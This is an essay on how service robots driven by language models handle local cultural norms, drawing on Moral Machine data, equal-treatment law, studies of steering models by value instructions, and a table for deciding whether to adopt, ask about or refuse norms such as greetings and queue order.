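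The reply also contained new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each preference after making their choices, with the middle position valuing both sides equally. The slider settings confirmed a strong preference for saving more people and younger people. They clearly contradicted the crash choices only on social status, where users had tended to save the higher-status person but wanted equal treatment when asked directly.

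### Would closer agreement be an improvement?

A robot should not follow local norms about social status. A robot that matched the Moral Machine scores would favour celebrities and chief executives most in Mexico, which has the highest status score of the four countries. Users of the survey generally rejected this preference when they could express a view on it directly. Awad and colleagues also found that people in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status less equally, so the robot would give poorer people the worst service in the countries where they are already furthest behind.

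Ng and Kasneci do not recommend this. They present the scores as a description and state that a robot need not put the majority first where that conflicts with rights or anti-discrimination law. But their categories run from best to worst, and agreement with the national order counts as better. In a third of the Mexican status cells, the models mostly chose the lower-status person and failed to put Mexico in the right order. The audit places these cells in its two most severe categories, although some owners would like a robot that made those choices.

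The audit can't detect equal treatment either. A robot that tossed a fair coin would choose each side about half the time in every country, and the countries' order would be random. Its expected tau would be 0, which the audit counts as a failure to distinguish between cultures. To test whether a model treats people equally, an audit should include "first come, first served" or "draw lots" as possible answers.

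Group size is different because it doesn't depend on who anyone is, and most people accept it as a reason for priority even when they can choose to treat everyone equally. If three people and one person face the same danger from smoke, it isn't obviously a mistake for a robot to help the three first in every country. But always following the larger group could leave out the same minority every day, such as a care home resident who is the only one to want a different activity. Taking turns would be fairer in that case.

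Age is the hardest of the three, because the preference for younger people remained strong when people used the sliders. Even so, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that distinctions by personal features such as age be prohibited. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that follows this rule should expect a backlash when a car fails to spare a child. A robot at a service desk can avoid the problem more easily by asking what each person needs.

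The audit is still useful for finding out what a model does. An owner who learns that a model nearly always favours the celebrity can stop using it for that decision. But concluding that a model needs correcting because it differs from the national preference requires a separate argument.

### What equal-treatment law covers

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits businesses and public bodies that serve the public from refusing someone a service, or providing a worse one, because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion, disability or sexual orientation. A hotel whose robot served men before women would almost certainly break this law. It could not defend itself by showing that local people do the same, and it would normally be responsible even if a language model had determined the order of service.

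The rules for age are looser. In services, the Act protects only adults from age discrimination, and it allows different treatment that is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A robot that always served people in their twenties before people in their seventies would need such a justification, and a survey about car crashes would be weak support for it. For disability, the Act requires reasonable adjustments and allows more favourable treatment, so a robot may give a wheelchair user priority.

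Unlike sex, social status isn't on the list, so British law generally lets a hotel decide whether to rebook a celebrity first. But a status rule is unlawful if it puts people of one ethnic group, for example, at a particular disadvantage and the hotel can't justify it.

The Act counts nationality as part of race, so even the conference robot's badge table is a legal risk. A guest who got a nod from two metres away while others got a warm welcome might argue that they were treated worse, although a different greeting isn't necessarily a worse one.

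Protection also varies between countries. In the United States, the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hotels and restaurants by race, colour, religion or national origin, but not by sex, which California's Unruh Act covers. European Union directives forbid discrimination in services by sex and by racial or ethnic origin. A developer who sells the same robot in all these places could keep a separate list of protected characteristics for each, but excluding every characteristic on any of the lists is simpler and safer.

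### Three views on who should decide

Some people think robots should follow local norms. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) treats matching each country's Moral Machine preferences as a goal, partly because an unadapted model isn't culturally neutral. A practical argument for following local norms is that people may reject a robot whose choices seem wrong to them.

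It is hard to decide whose norms count as the local ones. The same work acknowledges that values vary within a country. Women, poorer people and recent arrivals may have good reason to object to a norm that most of their neighbours accept, but a national average gives their views little weight.

Others would apply the same rights everywhere. This protects people who are outnumbered, and it lets a traveller know what to expect from any robot. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people want equal treatment when that is an option, though the participants came from only two Western countries. A critic can fairly ask who writes the list of rights and why a company in California should apply it in Jakarta. Rights also leave much undecided, because serving people in order of arrival, drawing lots and putting the most urgent case first can all be ways of treating people as equals.

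A third view is that the people who use the robot should decide, within legal limits. Residents of a care home know more about their lunch queue than researchers could learn from a survey, and they have to live with the decision. They might agree that people who eat slowly should get their food first. But a majority could also vote to serve itself first, and quiet residents may not speak up. The method works badly in hotels because guests often leave within days of voting.

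These views conflict less if they apply to different decisions. Local norms are a good guide to manners that put no burden on anyone else. Access to help needs rules that protect people from the majority, because the burden falls on someone who didn't choose it. Within those rules, users can decide how the queue works, as long as the same rule applies to all of them and anyone can challenge it. On status, this goes further than British law requires. A hotel may still sell faster service at a published price, but the robot shouldn't guess from people's clothes or fame who deserves it.

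### Can a robot put the chosen value first?

A rule is of little use if the robot ignores it. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this with 8,707 computer-generated pictures of household scenes and 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor to prevent a fall or try to comfort her. Language models wrote the scenes using details about World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries, and labelled each action with the value it served.

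Ten fairly small models that can interpret images chose what a robot should do. Without further instructions, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. This is a problem in a bedroom or bathroom, where a robot may have a plausible safety reason to look in on someone who wants to be alone.

The models also received instructions on which value to put first. When the requested value matched the one a model already favoured, the model chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, this fell to between 13% and 25%, averaging about 19%. A random choice would have been suitable about 20% of the time, so the instruction was practically useless in these cases.

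The models erred partly because they often didn't recognise which value an action served. But even when they did, they chose correctly only 16% to 29% of the time. Describing the value more specifically helped a little. Fine-tuning helped much more, raising one model's accuracy in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not trained on. Han and colleagues built those scenes and their labels the same way as the training set, so the improvement might be smaller in a real home.

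In the LUDIUS test of house rules, by contrast, models nearly always still passed when the researchers reversed the rules. Those rules named actions, such as serving children before elders, so an owner should write "knock and wait for an answer" rather than "respect privacy". The LUDIUS test also included larger models than Han and colleagues tested, and such models might cope better with abstract values too.

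The ten values in the main analysis include loyalty to the owner and obedience to the owner's commands but not fairness, so the results don't show whether the models treat members of a household fairly. A model that is easy to steer is also easy to steer towards an unfair rule, such as an owner's instruction to ignore the cleaner's questions. The most important limits therefore shouldn't depend on the language model. For example, an ordinary program can hand out numbered tickets and call them in order, while the language model only tells people how long they will have to wait.

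### Adopt, ask first or refuse

A developer can sort local norms with a few questions, starting with the most serious:

1. Does the norm give someone less help, a longer wait or less respect because of sex, race, religion, age, status or a similar characteristic? If so, the robot should refuse it. If there is a real need behind the norm, the developer should write a rule about that need.
2. Does it involve touching someone, revealing something about them or guessing which group they belong to, or do people at the site differ widely about it? If so, the robot should ask first or let the person make the first move.
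3. Do local people confirm that the norm is current and suits the site? If so, the robot can adopt it for everyone, and anyone can opt out. If not, it should keep its plain default.

The table applies these questions to some possible norms.

| Norm | Decision | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting: staff nod to every visitor | Adopt | Nods to everyone |
| Greeting: visitors from one country usually bow | Ask first | Nods, and bows only for visitors who have chosen it |
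| Greeting: staff greet the husband and ignore the wife | Refuse | Greets both in the same way |
| Touch: people shake hands when they meet | Ask first | Keeps its hand down until the visitor offers one |
| Touch: adults pat children on the head | Refuse | Doesn't touch the child |
| Queue: new arrivals ask who is last | Adopt | Joins in, and tells people who is last |
| Queue: older people go ahead | Refuse as an automatic rule | Offers a seat or an earlier turn to anyone who has difficulty standing |
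| Queue: important people go first | Refuse | Keeps to the order of arrival |

Some people don't shake hands with the opposite sex for religious reasons. A robot that followed this norm automatically would have to guess each visitor's sex and religion, and would then treat men and women differently. It can respect the norm without guessing by waiting for the visitor to offer a hand. A robot should not pat small children on the head, even where this is customary, because they can't easily refuse and the robot has no need to do it.

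The questions don't settle every case. In some places, people let an older person go first mainly out of respect, so an older visitor may feel slighted when the robot offers a seat only to people who have difficulty standing. The staff could ask regular visitors of all ages whether they want to keep the custom. If nearly everyone does and the law allows it, the robot can tell the queue that people are welcome to let someone else go ahead. Those who give up their place then do so by choice, and the robot still calls everyone else in order.
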